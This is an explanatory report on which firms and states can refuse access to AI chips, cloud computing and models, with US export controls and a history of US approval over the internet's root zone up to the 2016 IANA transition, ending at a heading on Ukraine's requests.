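# Who can refuse access to AI chips, cloud computing and models

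## The layers of AI supply and the ways to refuse access

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a chain of goods and services, and at several steps one or a few firms supply nearly everyone. Developers of large AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips. A handful of factories make these chips, and they need machines from one Dutch company. Most users of AI do not own such chips. They rent computing power or send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Each of these suppliers can refuse a customer, and so can a state whose laws the supplier must obey. The United States has gone furthest in restricting access. It has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its rules to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

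A control point is a step in the supply chain that few parties can provide and others cannot quickly replace. Whoever holds one has a veto, meaning they can stop a transaction that the other parties have agreed to.

### From lithography machines to download sites

Chipmaking starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, of the Netherlands, supplies all makers of AI chips with their lithography machines, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The newest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the two other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon of Japan, have never brought one to market. ASML has also bought or invested in several of its own suppliers, so a rival would have to rebuild much of the supply chain. Exports of the machines need a Dutch licence. Späth (2026) points out in *The Great AI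 Game* that the machines also contain critical American parts, which Washington can threaten to withhold.

The factories are nearly as concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, held more than 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and about 90 per cent of the contracts for the most advanced chips. Its management put its share of AI chips at 99 per cent. Samsung of South Korea comes second by revenue. Intel invested $32 billion before starting large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States, which suggests how expensive it is to enter the market. Governments have paid TSMC to build elsewhere, including up to $6.6 billion from the US government for Arizona. Späth still expects TSMC's most advanced processes to stay in Taiwan, because they give other countries a reason to care about the island's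 safety.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half of that market, and Samsung and the American firm Micron are the other main suppliers.

Nvidia, an American company with no factories of its own, designs most AI chips. It has over 80 per cent of the market for AI graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. It keeps this share partly because programmers have built their work around CUDA, its environment for running code on its processors, so a customer who changes chips may have to change code too. AMD is the nearest competitor. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, but customers have mostly been able to use these only through each company's own cloud service. China is becoming a separate market, and the OECD cites estimates for 2025 that put Nvidia's share there at 54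 per cent and Huawei's at 28 per cent. Chip designers everywhere depend on specialised software, and three firms (Cadence and Synopsys of the United States and Arm of Britain) hold over 60 per cent of that market.

The next layer above chips is data centres. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the largest businesses that rent out computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also American, offer the leading hosted models, which stay on a company's servers while users reach them over a network. US law binds all of these firms, and in June 2026 Anthropic became the subject of a US export order.

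Some developers instead publish their models' parameters, called open weights, for anyone to download and run. Hugging Face, an American company, operates the best-known download site, and Alibaba operates a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. A dominant download site has much less power to refuse access than a dominant chip factory, since anyone with a copy of a model can post it elsewhere. Open models have repeatedly come close to the best closed ones within months, and Späth regards them as the main reason states outside the United States and China still have access to advanced AI.

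### Refusing, cutting off and watching

A supplier's power over a customer depends on what the supplier hands over. A chipmaker can refuse to sell a chip, but it cannot deny access once the customer has it. A cloud company keeps the chips, so it can also carry out a cut-off, the withdrawal of access that a user already has. The company can monitor customers' work because that work runs on its machines.

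| Layer | States whose law binds the main suppliers | Cut-off after delivery | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands; United States through American parts | Slow, by withholding parts and servicing | Condition of the machines it services |
| Chip factories | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Future production only | Designs and orders |
| Memory | South Korea, United States | Future deliveries only | Orders |
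| Chip design | United States; China for Huawei | Future chips and software updates | Orders, but little of the use |
| Cloud data centres | United States, and the state where the building stands | Immediate | Chip-hours, power draw, network traffic |
| Hosted models | United States | Immediate | Requests and answers |
| Download sites | United States, China | None for copies already made | Downloads, but not use |

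Cloud companies can monitor how customers use their chips without new equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what they already record for billing and fraud detection: chip type, hours of use, how the chips are connected, and electricity and bandwidth use. Classifiers using such data have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That figure comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads that customers have disguised. Each company can also monitor only its own machines, and a customer can split a job among several providers or run it on chips it owns.

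### When a supplier becomes a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how states exploit such positions. It examines the shape of whole networks, whereas older theories of trade treated dependence as a relation between two countries, and often as a mutual one. A few hubs come to carry most of a network's traffic because new users tend to join the hub with the most connections, large operators have lower costs, and central firms learn faster than others. Businesses build these hubs for profit, but a state with authority over a hub can then use it for another purpose, which the paper calls weaponized interdependence.

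"Weaponized Interdependence" distinguishes two ways a state can use its control of a network hub. In the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, the state collects information that passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it denies adversaries the use of the hub or penalises them for using it.

A state may be able to demand data from a network without being able to cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman compared SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers, with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and the domestic institutions to demand data and to shut others out, so long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could demand data from the companies at the hubs, but it had no institutions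 for ordering that another state be cut off, even though its government used to approve every change to the root zone, the file at the top of the internet's naming system.

Three conditions matter for AI supply: there must be few suppliers, substitution must be slow, and the state must have legal reach over the supplier. The second is the most open to dispute. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman were answering, expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman accept that networks may change in the long run and claim only that they resist change in the short to medium term. They also exclude ordinary commodity markets with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. A chip factory differs somewhat from a hub like SWIFT, because nobody orders from TSMC just to reach its other customers. TSMC's position rests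 on scale and accumulated skill, which Farrell and Newman name among the causes of concentration, but a determined state can try to buy both.

China is trying to make its own advanced AI chips. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls that a fraction of Chinese demand and reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top chip in 2026. Even meeting that target would not put Huawei level with Nvidia, because Rostoum still sees a material gap between the two companies' chips for training the largest models. Whoever controls the supply of advanced AI chips can therefore refuse access now, but cannot assume that this power will last.

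### How US export law works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to items that are "subject to the EAR". *Part 734* of the regulations defines this phrase to cover everything inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. The phrase also covers many foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. That share is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for a few destinations, and for certain items any amount counts. The regulations exclude most software that its owner has published without limits on further distribution, and publishers of open weights can rely on this exemption.

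The seller of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a transaction, only if a specific provision requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. The same chip can therefore require a licence for one buyer but not for another.

The Entity List is the best-known rule about who receives an item. It names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) say that American companies may still deal with a listed party, though many listed parties face a policy of denial for items subject to the EAR. A listing can also affect things the organisation already has. For example, the supplier of its software may need a licence to send a new key when the old one expires. BIS (2008) wrote explicitly into the rules that a listed party has a right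 to ask for removal or a change. These requests go to the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments that also decides on listings.

Much of American power over chips comes from the foreign direct product rule. It can bring a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Each version of the rule adds a test of destination or recipient. The version for listed companies can cover early stages of production. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* gives the example of a foreign wafer maker that sells to a foreign chip manufacturer. If the wafer meets the production test, and its maker knows that a company covered by this version is a party to the deal for the finished chip, the wafer maker needs a licence to send it even to the manufacturer.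 For AI chips, the destination test covers "any location worldwide".

BIS can require one company to get a licence for a particular item or customer without publishing a rule. It does this by sending the company an is-informed letter. For foreign-made goods, BIS can give the notice orally, provided that one of two named officials or their designee signs a written version within two working days. Competitors that have not received a letter can keep selling unless another rule stops them.

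An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, for instance by showing a colleague a document, the law treats this as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### A chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants a fast AI chip for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The chip comes from a factory in Taiwan that uses American equipment, and it will never pass through the United States.

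Taiwan can stop the sale because the factory and the port are on its territory. An American licence would not override that refusal, since compliance with the EAR does not release anyone from foreign law. Malaysia can block the chip's import but cannot force anyone to supply it. The Netherlands, whose machine printed the circuits, has no authority over this sale and could at most refuse the factory its next machine.

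The United States can also stop the sale. The chip is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the factory's American equipment and the type of chip together satisfy the foreign direct product rule. Whether it needs a licence depends on the date. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that under an October 2023 rule, the bar on sales to third countries applied to chips for entities headquartered in China or Macau, so it did not cover a Malaysian company buying for itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, advanced chips bound for Malaysia have needed a licence whatever their use. However, no licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

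The Taiwanese factory has a practical reason to obey a foreign agency: it also needs American equipment and software for its next chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, did not contest the arrangement. He told reporters that anyone who wants such a chip from the United States has to follow US rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*.

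### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to this sale and to every other refusal, from the root zone to the download sites: who controls access, what instrument do they use, how quickly does the refusal take effect, who can appeal, and what ways around it exist?

For the imaginary chip, BIS holds the control that changed in November 2026, though Taiwan has its own veto. The control is a licence requirement based on the foreign direct product rule. BIS released the text on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with 30 days' grace for shipments already on their way, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026). Options for appeal are limited. The seller can apply for a licence, which BIS considers case by case, and anyone can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Malaysia's government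 asked Washington for clarification.

The company could get around the new requirement by renting capacity from a neighbouring American-owned data centre or by building in a country the requirement does not cover. Smuggling is another way, but it is illegal. Malaysia is investigating allegations that restricted chips passed through the country, although Johari said in November that he had yet to see documents showing that any data centre tenant had traded them.

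## The US government's approval of changes to the internet's root, 1998 to 2014

For most of the internet's commercial life, nobody could change its root zone without approval from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. This requirement lasted until NTIA's contract for the work expired in 2016.

### One list for everyone

Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. To reach a site whose name ends in .fr, a user's computer must first find the servers that hold the records for .fr. The root zone is the file that lists those servers for every top-level domain, such as .fr. It doesn't list individual sites. The registry for .fr, the organisation that runs the domain, decides who gets a name under it.

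A single root zone makes each name lead to the same place everywhere. If two organisations published competing lists and gave .shop to different registries, the same address could open different sites depending on which list the user's internet provider consulted. The root zone is a small file, and anyone can copy it or publish a rival, but almost nobody can reach a domain that appears only in a rival list. Registries, providers and users therefore all gain from using the same list as everyone else. Farrell and Newman described the same pull towards the busiest hub, and it gives power to whoever can refuse an entry in the shared list.

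### How a change reached the file

Under the old system, if New Zealand's registry wanted to replace one of the servers that answer for .nz, it filed a request with ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. It could file online or by email, phone, fax or post, according to ICANN's *Processing Root Zone Management Change Requests*. ICANN handled these requests under a contract with NTIA for the IANA functions, the clerical tasks of maintaining the root zone, the internet's number blocks and its protocol registries. ICANN's staff ran technical checks and asked the registry's own contacts to confirm the request. In a cryptographically signed email to NTIA, they then summarised the change, certified that ICANN had followed its procedures and asked for authorisation.

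NTIA staff then checked that ICANN's message had come securely, with the standard information and the certification (NTIA slides, 2014). If they could not confirm that ICANN had followed the process, they returned the request for clarification (ICANN, *Simplified Flow Chart for Registry Changes at IANA*). Otherwise, they authorised Verisign, an American company that also runs .com, to make the change. Verisign ran its own checks, edited the file and distributed it to the operators of the thirteen root servers, which answer queries from around the world.

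Transferring a whole domain to a new registry required an extra approval. NTIA had to accept ICANN's report on the transfer before ICANN could submit the changes to the file.

The root server operators distributed what ICANN, NTIA and Verisign produced and did not act as a further check. In the 2011 mailing-list thread *ICANN to allow commercial gTLDs*, David Conrad recalled the operators' position that editing the root's contents was not their job, and Paul Vixie, whose organisation ran one of the servers, confirmed it.

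All this usually took a few days. IANA's *C.4.4 Performance Standards Report* (2014) gives the dates for each request completed that February. One request for .nz arrived on 10 February, went to NTIA on the 11th and was complete on the 12th. ICANN had a target of 21 days for routine changes, and 23 of the 24 requests completed that month met it. The exception was .an, the domain of the Netherlands Antilles, which took 31 days, but 29 of those passed before ICANN had a validated request. Twelve of the 24 requests were complete on the day ICANN sent them to NTIA, and six more were complete the next day. The other six all ran over a weekend.

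ICANN's *Root Zone and WHOIS Database Changes* reports similar results for a larger sample of about 565 changes between September 2013 and January 2015. The median time from the registry's confirmation to completion was three days, and only 27 changes took longer than nine. Registries took an average of 3.2 days to confirm their own requests. However, the analysts excluded four requests that had taken more than a year, because they could not establish when ICANN had received them. A politically motivated delay would most likely be among such outliers, so the averages are poor evidence of whether one ever occurred.

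Creating a domain or transferring it to a new registry took an average of 17.6 days in the month to mid-April 2014, compared with 6.2 days for changes of server, according to IANA's *Root Processing Times* (2014). NTIA, which received 99 requests of all kinds in November 2014, gave the response time for its own part of the process as between one and 24 hours.

### What NTIA could refuse

NTIA called its role "clerical and administrative" and said that it made no judgement about content. That seems a fair description of its daily work, but because changes needed its authorisation, NTIA could also refuse them. It stood between ICANN, which processed requests, and Verisign, which edited the file, because it had a separate agreement with each.

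If NTIA withheld approval, a new domain would not come into being, and an existing domain would keep working with its old entry. The old entry would do little harm at first, but the harm could become serious if the domain's registry needed to replace failing servers. To cut off an existing domain, NTIA would have had to get Verisign to delete its entry, and the published procedure included no step that let NTIA start a change itself.

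It is unclear how much protection the procedure offered. Karl Auerbach, commenting on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014), pointed out that nobody had formally imposed these steps on NTIA. Verisign acted on NTIA's authorisation and might not have resisted a direct order to delete a country. The flow chart also shows no way to appeal against NTIA, only a step for returning requests to ICANN for clarification.

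NTIA could also change the contractor, since its contracts with ICANN ran for limited periods. In the last full round, it cancelled its first call for bids because it thought no proposal met the global community's requirements, according to BTW Media's *NTIA's IANA contract as a source of discipline*. It issued a new call in April 2012, and ICANN won the contract that July. Kehl (2015), in *Statement of Danielle L. Kehl*, told a congressional subcommittee that the ability to reopen the contract had let NTIA extract promises from ICANN about how ICANN governed itself. But BTW Media calls the contract a narrow instrument, since heavy use of it could have damaged the stability it existed to protect.

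ICANN's board decided which new top-level domains to create, after taking advice from governments through the Governmental Advisory Committee. NTIA did not write naming policy, but it did try to use the contract to shape those decisions. In June 2011 it proposed a clause that would have required ICANN to document "consensus support from relevant stakeholders" for each new domain. Murphy (2011), in *US resurrects the controversial new TLDs veto*, called this a back-door veto for governments, because NTIA could have treated approval over their objections as a breach of contract. NTIA said in 2014 that it was checking only that ICANN had certified its process.

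### How the US government came to hold the approval

The government's power to approve changes grew out of research contracts. US agencies had paid the small group of researchers who built and ran the naming system, most notably Jon Postel of the University of Southern California. At the start of 1998, Postel was running IANA under a Defense Department contract. Network Solutions, which Verisign later bought, ran the master root server under another federal contract, and the other root servers copied the root zone file from it.

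In late January 1998 Postel asked the operators of those other servers to copy the file from IANA's machine instead. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five had switched, while the Internet Hall of Fame says eight did. Users noticed nothing, because both machines held the same data. According to a recollection in the mailing-list thread *Jon Postel's papers*, one operator told Network Solutions about the request, and the company went to Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's senior adviser on the internet. Magaziner had a bad-tempered phone call with Postel and the university's lawyers on about 30 January. Postel ended the redirection in early February and described it as a test.

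People who knew Postel still disagree about his motives. A contributor to another thread, *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, had a tape of Magaziner saying that Postel suggested the word "test" to save face. A different contributor, in *DNS root redirection test*, remembers a contingency plan. By this account, Network Solutions had been talking as if it might break away and keep the master copy, and Postel wanted to know whether the others could bypass it.

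About a dozen operators could move the internet's root by changing where they copied it from, with no new equipment and no interruption for users. A call from the White House to Postel, whose work depended on federal contracts, stopped them. Becky Burr of the Commerce Department complained that Postel had acted without consultation, and a Network Solutions spokesman asked who had the authority to change such infrastructure.

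In June 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy statement known as the White Paper. Under its terms, as Kehl summarises them, the government would recognise a new non-profit corporation with its headquarters in the United States and a board representing internet users and businesses around the world. The government would keep its own role only until the handover to the private sector was complete. ICANN was formed that autumn as a California corporation, apparently because Postel, who died that October, had lived and worked there.

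The original plan was to finish the handover by September 2000, as Murphy notes. Instead, the government had ICANN perform the IANA functions on its behalf from February 2000, renewed the arrangement several times and continued to approve every change to the root.

### The .xxx dispute

The Commerce Department came closest to using its veto in the case of .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. ICM Registry applied for the domain in 2000 and failed, then applied again in 2004, when ICANN was considering domains sponsored by a defined community. An evaluation panel doubted that the pornography business was such a community, but ICANN's board took up the question itself and voted 6 to 3 on 1 June 2005 to negotiate a contract. The chairman of the Governmental Advisory Committee had written in April that no member had expressed reservations.

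By August, ICM and ICANN had a draft contract, and ICANN's board planned to vote on it on the 16th. On the 11th, Michael Gallagher, the Commerce Department official who headed NTIA, wrote to the board's chairman, Vint Cerf. He said the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails opposing the domain, and he asked for more time to hear objections. The chairman of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee made a similar request the next day, after ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, suggested it.

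Gallagher did not threaten a veto in his letter. But internal emails that ICM later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that Commerce officials had seemed to favour the domain until American religious groups campaigned against it. The emails also indicated that the department would keep .xxx out of the root if ICANN approved it without US consent. This account comes from the three arbitrators who later reviewed the case, in a declaration that ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another dispute.

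The board put off its vote and asked for more contract terms. In May 2006 it turned down a revised contract by 9 votes to 5 but let ICM try again. On 30 March 2007 it rejected the application outright, also by 9 to 5. The majority cited the lack of a clear sponsoring community and feared that ICANN would end up policing content. Susan Crawford, who voted against the rejection, said that ICANN was created to prevent "chokepoint control over the domain name system" by governments.

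ICM then became the first company to use ICANN's independent review process. In February 2010, the arbitrators found by two to one that the board had accepted the sponsoring community in June 2005 and had broken its own rules by reopening the question. Their finding was only advisory. The dissenting arbitrator, Dickran Tevrizian, feared that the finding would let any disgruntled party second-guess ICANN's administration.

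When they considered American pressure, the arbitrators thought governments' views had been "undoubtedly very influential" but could not say they had been decisive. Several other governments had also objected, and board members denied bowing to pressure. The arbitrators added that a board that had simply given in would have rejected the application much sooner.

Elizabeth Williams, who had chaired the evaluation of sponsorship, however, testified that Twomey had told her he was anxious after Gallagher's letter. She said that if the government had refused to add a domain to the root after ICANN had accepted it, this would have called into question ICANN's "entire reason for existence". ICANN therefore had good reason not to submit a request that the government might refuse. The absence of formal vetoes therefore does not show that the veto had no effect, although nobody can tell how much of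 the board's change of mind it explains.

A clearer test came in 2011, after ICANN's board had accepted some of the arbitrators' findings. On 18 March the board approved .xxx by 9 votes to 3, with four abstentions, according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011). The governments' committee had told the board that no member actively supported the domain, but it had not reached a consensus against it (GAC, 2011). This time the US government openly opposed the domain. Lawrence Strickling, who now ran NTIA, said ICANN had ignored the clear advice of governments worldwide.

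On 6 April Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner for digital policy, asked the Commerce Department to delay adding .xxx to the root so that governments could discuss the decision. About nine days later NTIA nevertheless instructed Verisign to add it, and the first .xxx sites were working by 16 April. Strickling replied to Kroes that he agreed with her about the decision, but that reversing it unilaterally would not be in the long-term interest of the United States or of internet users. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, had warned that interference would "completely kill ICANN" and open the naming system to control by governments, as quoted in Domain Incite's *US upset with ICANN over .xxx*.

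NTIA approved the domain within a month of the vote, even though it had the power to refuse, disliked the domain and had received a European request to delay it. According to Murphy, ICM campaigned for almost 11 years and spent almost $20 million. ICANN's own decisions and the challenge to them took up most of that time, and NTIA's approval took very little.

### The quarrel at the 2005 summit

Gallagher's letter came at an awkward time for the US government. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference held in Tunis in November 2005, many governments wanted to end the special American role. They objected that one government could, in principle, remove another country's domain from the internet. American officials answered that the United States had never done so and that replacing it with a UN body would invite censorship.

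The objection was legally and technically sound. Verisign was an American company under an agreement with NTIA, and it had the only master copy of the root. Internet providers store copies of root entries for up to two days, so the deletion of a country's domain would have spread within days. Most users, including many inside the country, would then have been unable to reach sites under that domain by name.

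A country could still have worked around a change to its entry. Some root server operators were outside the United States, and Postel had shown in 1998 that operators could take the root file from another source. A government could also have ordered its own internet providers to keep using the old entry. These measures would have worked best inside the country. Elsewhere, it would have needed thousands of providers to take its side, or root server operators to drop their usual refusal to edit the file. A small state would have found this harder to arrange than a large one.

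The American claim of restraint is also consistent with the known record, since no case has come to light in which Washington had a country's domain deleted. But that record did not bind later administrations, and the .xxx emails showed officials contemplating a refusal in the summer before the summit. A better reason to expect restraint was that using the power could have undermined it. Removing even one country would have given every other government a reason to build or back a rival root, and American approval mattered because the world relied on a single one. This argument is strongest against casual use. It is less reassuring for a country in a serious conflict with the United States, because Washington might then accept the loss of influence.

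The .xxx case lends some support to the American argument about censorship. Brazil said that content was relevant when ICANN created a space linked to pornography. Sweden wrote that pornography was incompatible with its goals for gender equality, and Australia said it was strongly opposed. Giving more governments a formal say would have meant more objections of this kind. Some governments later pressed for such a say. In 2011, as Kehl recounts, India proposed a UN committee of 50 countries that would have taken over many of ICANN's policy functions.

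Yet an American campaign derailed .xxx in 2005 by working through the US government, so keeping the approval in Washington did not keep content out of the decision. A UN body would not necessarily have refused more domains. If it had needed general agreement to block a domain, it might have blocked very few, since governments could not agree on a clear objection to .xxx in 2011. If it had needed every member's consent to add a domain, any one member could have blocked a domain over its content. The US argument against "a UN body" was therefore weak under the first rule and strong under the second, and the term could have meant a body with either rule.

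At the Tunis summit, governments agreed that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain. They also set up the Internet Governance Forum, where they could discuss such matters but not decide them. Changes to every country's entry in the root still needed NTIA's approval.

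## The end of that approval in 2016 and the requests to cut off Russia and Iran

NTIA let its contract with ICANN expire at the end of 30 September 2016, which ended the US government's power to approve root zone changes. The handover came sixteen years later than first planned.

### Why Washington gave it up

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began disclosing how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. The disclosures made it harder for American officials to argue that other countries could trust the United States with a special role, even though approving changes to the root zone gave NTIA no access to anyone's messages.

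In October 2013 the heads of ten organisations that coordinate the internet's technical systems, including ICANN, met in Uruguay. Their joint *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013) expressed strong concern about surveillance and called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. ICANN's president was therefore publicly asking for looser ties to the US government, which had hired ICANN.

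In March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role. It cited the 1998 promise, ICANN's greater maturity and growing international support for how ICANN worked. It didn't mention surveillance, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that Snowden affected the timing. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) was more open about foreign pressure. It said that the American role had long irritated other governments, and that their calls for a UN agency to take over would grow louder if the United States kept it.

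NTIA asked ICANN to gather proposals for a replacement and set four conditions. The plan had to support "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, user groups and governments decide together. It also had to keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA separately ruled out any plan that gave its role to a government-led or intergovernmental body. Without that restriction, the veto could have passed from one government to a group of governments.

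ICANN delivered the plan in March 2016. By then NTIA had extended the contract, which would otherwise have ended in September 2015.

### The opponents' case

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the opposition in Congress. He and his allies called the plan an internet giveaway to countries like Russia and China. *Government Blesses ICANN Transition* (Schaefer and Rosenzweig, 2016) made a more careful case. It pointed out that governments would for the first time be able to vote on ICANN's bylaws, its budget and the dismissal of its board, and that the board would find it harder to reject governments' advice. Schaefer and Rosenzweig wanted NTIA to remain able to take back its role while ICANN tried out the new rules.

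They were right that governments gained a vote, but a limited one. NTIA answered that the Governmental Advisory Committee could not use the new powers alone. The share of the board needed to reject the committee's advice would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but only for advice that no government had objected to. The United States sits on the committee, so it could deny any advice this protection by objecting to it.

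Schaefer and Rosenzweig also worried about .mil and .gov, which the US military and government use. ICANN had promised in an exchange of letters not to change these domains without written American approval, but Schaefer and Rosenzweig wanted a binding contract.

Cruz argued that ending the approval would dispose of federal property without the authorisation of Congress, which the US Constitution requires. He and three other members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether government property was involved. GAO's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) concluded that the root zone file was probably not government property. The auditors found no federal patent or copyright in it. Anyone could get a copy for free, and nobody seemed to have the right to keep others from using it,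 which is a central part of ownership. The auditors hedged this finding because they could not obtain the research contracts under which the file was first created.

The government owned the right to have ICANN and Verisign keep doing the work they had agreed to do. Ending the contracts early would have disposed of that right, which GAO thought NTIA had the authority to do, but letting a contract run out did not dispose of any property.

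Congress had also barred NTIA from spending that fiscal year's money on giving up its role. The fiscal year and the contract both ended on 30 September, so the handover itself fell just outside the ban. Cruz argued that NTIA had already broken the law by paying for the preparations. He then tried to add a new ban to a spending bill but failed.

On 29 September the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. They repeated the property argument and added that ICANN might restrict free speech. Judge George Hanks heard them the next day, hours before the contract ended. According to The Register's *Transcripts* (2016), he asked how harm by other governments could breach the First Amendment, which restrains only the US government. The states' lawyer replied that the US government was handing over a licensing power without any duty to protect speech. Hanks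 refused to stop the handover. In his written order, quoted in Murphy's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016), he added that any past misconduct by ICANN had happened under the oversight the states wanted to keep.

Hanks ruled only on the emergency request, though he thought the states unlikely to win at trial. The states dropped the case two weeks later, before any trial, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016). Their own lawyer had told the judge that NTIA's rights would for all practical purposes end with the contract. Cruz kept trying to undo the transition, but it has stood. Brookings' *U.S. government should not reverse course on internet governance transition* says he held up the nomination of NTIA's next head, David Redl, who apparently promised him a panel of experts on "unwinding" the handover.

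### What replaced it

Nobody took over NTIA's check on individual changes. ICANN now sends each change straight to Verisign. The two organizations ran the new system alongside the old one for 90 days in 2016 to test it. The clerical work moved to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a new non-profit that ICANN controls. A committee of PTI's customers monitors its performance, and ICANN's bylaws set out a process for taking the naming work away from it.

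A new body, the Empowered Community, took over part of NTIA's other role, as a check on ICANN itself. Its five members are existing groups within ICANN. They represent the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country domains, the businesses and other groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. The Empowered Community formally appoints 15 of the board's 16 voting directors, though it must accept whomever the nominating groups choose. Government officials cannot be directors.

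ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set different thresholds for its powers:

| Decision | Members needed in favour | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | 3 | 1 |
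| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |

Governments cannot vote when the other members challenge a board decision that followed the governments' agreed advice. Three votes are then enough where the rules would otherwise require four.

None of these powers covers individual entries in the root zone, and all of them are slow to use. A member that wants to reject a budget has to get a second member's support within seven days after the petition period ends. ICANN then normally has 21 days to hold a public forum, and the members have another 21 to decide. NTIA used to answer a request within a day. If the board ignores a valid decision, the Empowered Community can go to mediation, to independent review or to court.

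A dispute in 2026 showed how hard the first step can be. In May the board approved a bylaw change that let ICANN pause some of the periodic reviews of its own work. The committee for individual users petitioned to reject the change. Its representative wrote that it might be better for ICANN to remain in breach of its bylaws than to sidestep them in this way (Zuck, 2026, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*). No other member supported the petition, and it lapsed on 9 June (Empowered Community Administration, 2026, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*). Two days later Avri Doria, a long-time participant, told a public forum that she had been part of several unsuccessful appeals to the Empowered Community (transcript in ICANN, 2026).

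The forum was about a less contentious matter, changes to the oversight of PTI. Four members approved the changes by early July. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) does not list the governments' committee among them. Governments did not use their vote in either case to take control of ICANN, the outcome opponents had feared in 2016. However, both cases concerned ICANN's internal procedures, so they are weak tests of that fear.

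### What stayed American

ICANN, PTI and the Empowered Community are all Californian organisations. The Empowered Community has no staff or property and uses ICANN's address. Because ICANN is Californian, a court in California can order it to obey its bylaws, which makes the new powers enforceable. Other American courts can also hear claims against ICANN, and US competition law applies to it.

American sanctions law also binds ICANN. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control forbids US companies and citizens to deal with people and organisations on its lists, and with most parties in a few countries, unless an exemption or licence allows it. ICANN may therefore need the Treasury's permission to give a registry in a sanctioned country services that registries elsewhere receive automatically. In 2018 a working group of ICANN's community recommended that ICANN seek a general licence, so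 that it would not have to ask case by case.

Since 2016, Verisign has produced the root zone under a contract with ICANN. It also has an older agreement with NTIA, which now mainly gives the Commerce Department a say over .com, including the price that Verisign may charge for each name. This arrangement is easy to misread, and John (2024), a regular at ICANN meetings, mistakenly wrote on a network operators' mailing list that Verisign still produced the root zone under a contract with NTIA.

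American authorities control .com much more directly than other countries' domains. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 website names used by an Iranian state broadcasting group, including presstv.com, saying that the group had used American domains without a Treasury licence. Visitors saw an American seizure notice instead of the site. Press TV, Iran's English-language news channel, was still available at its .ir address because the seizure did not affect Iran's entry in the root.

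### Ukraine's requests

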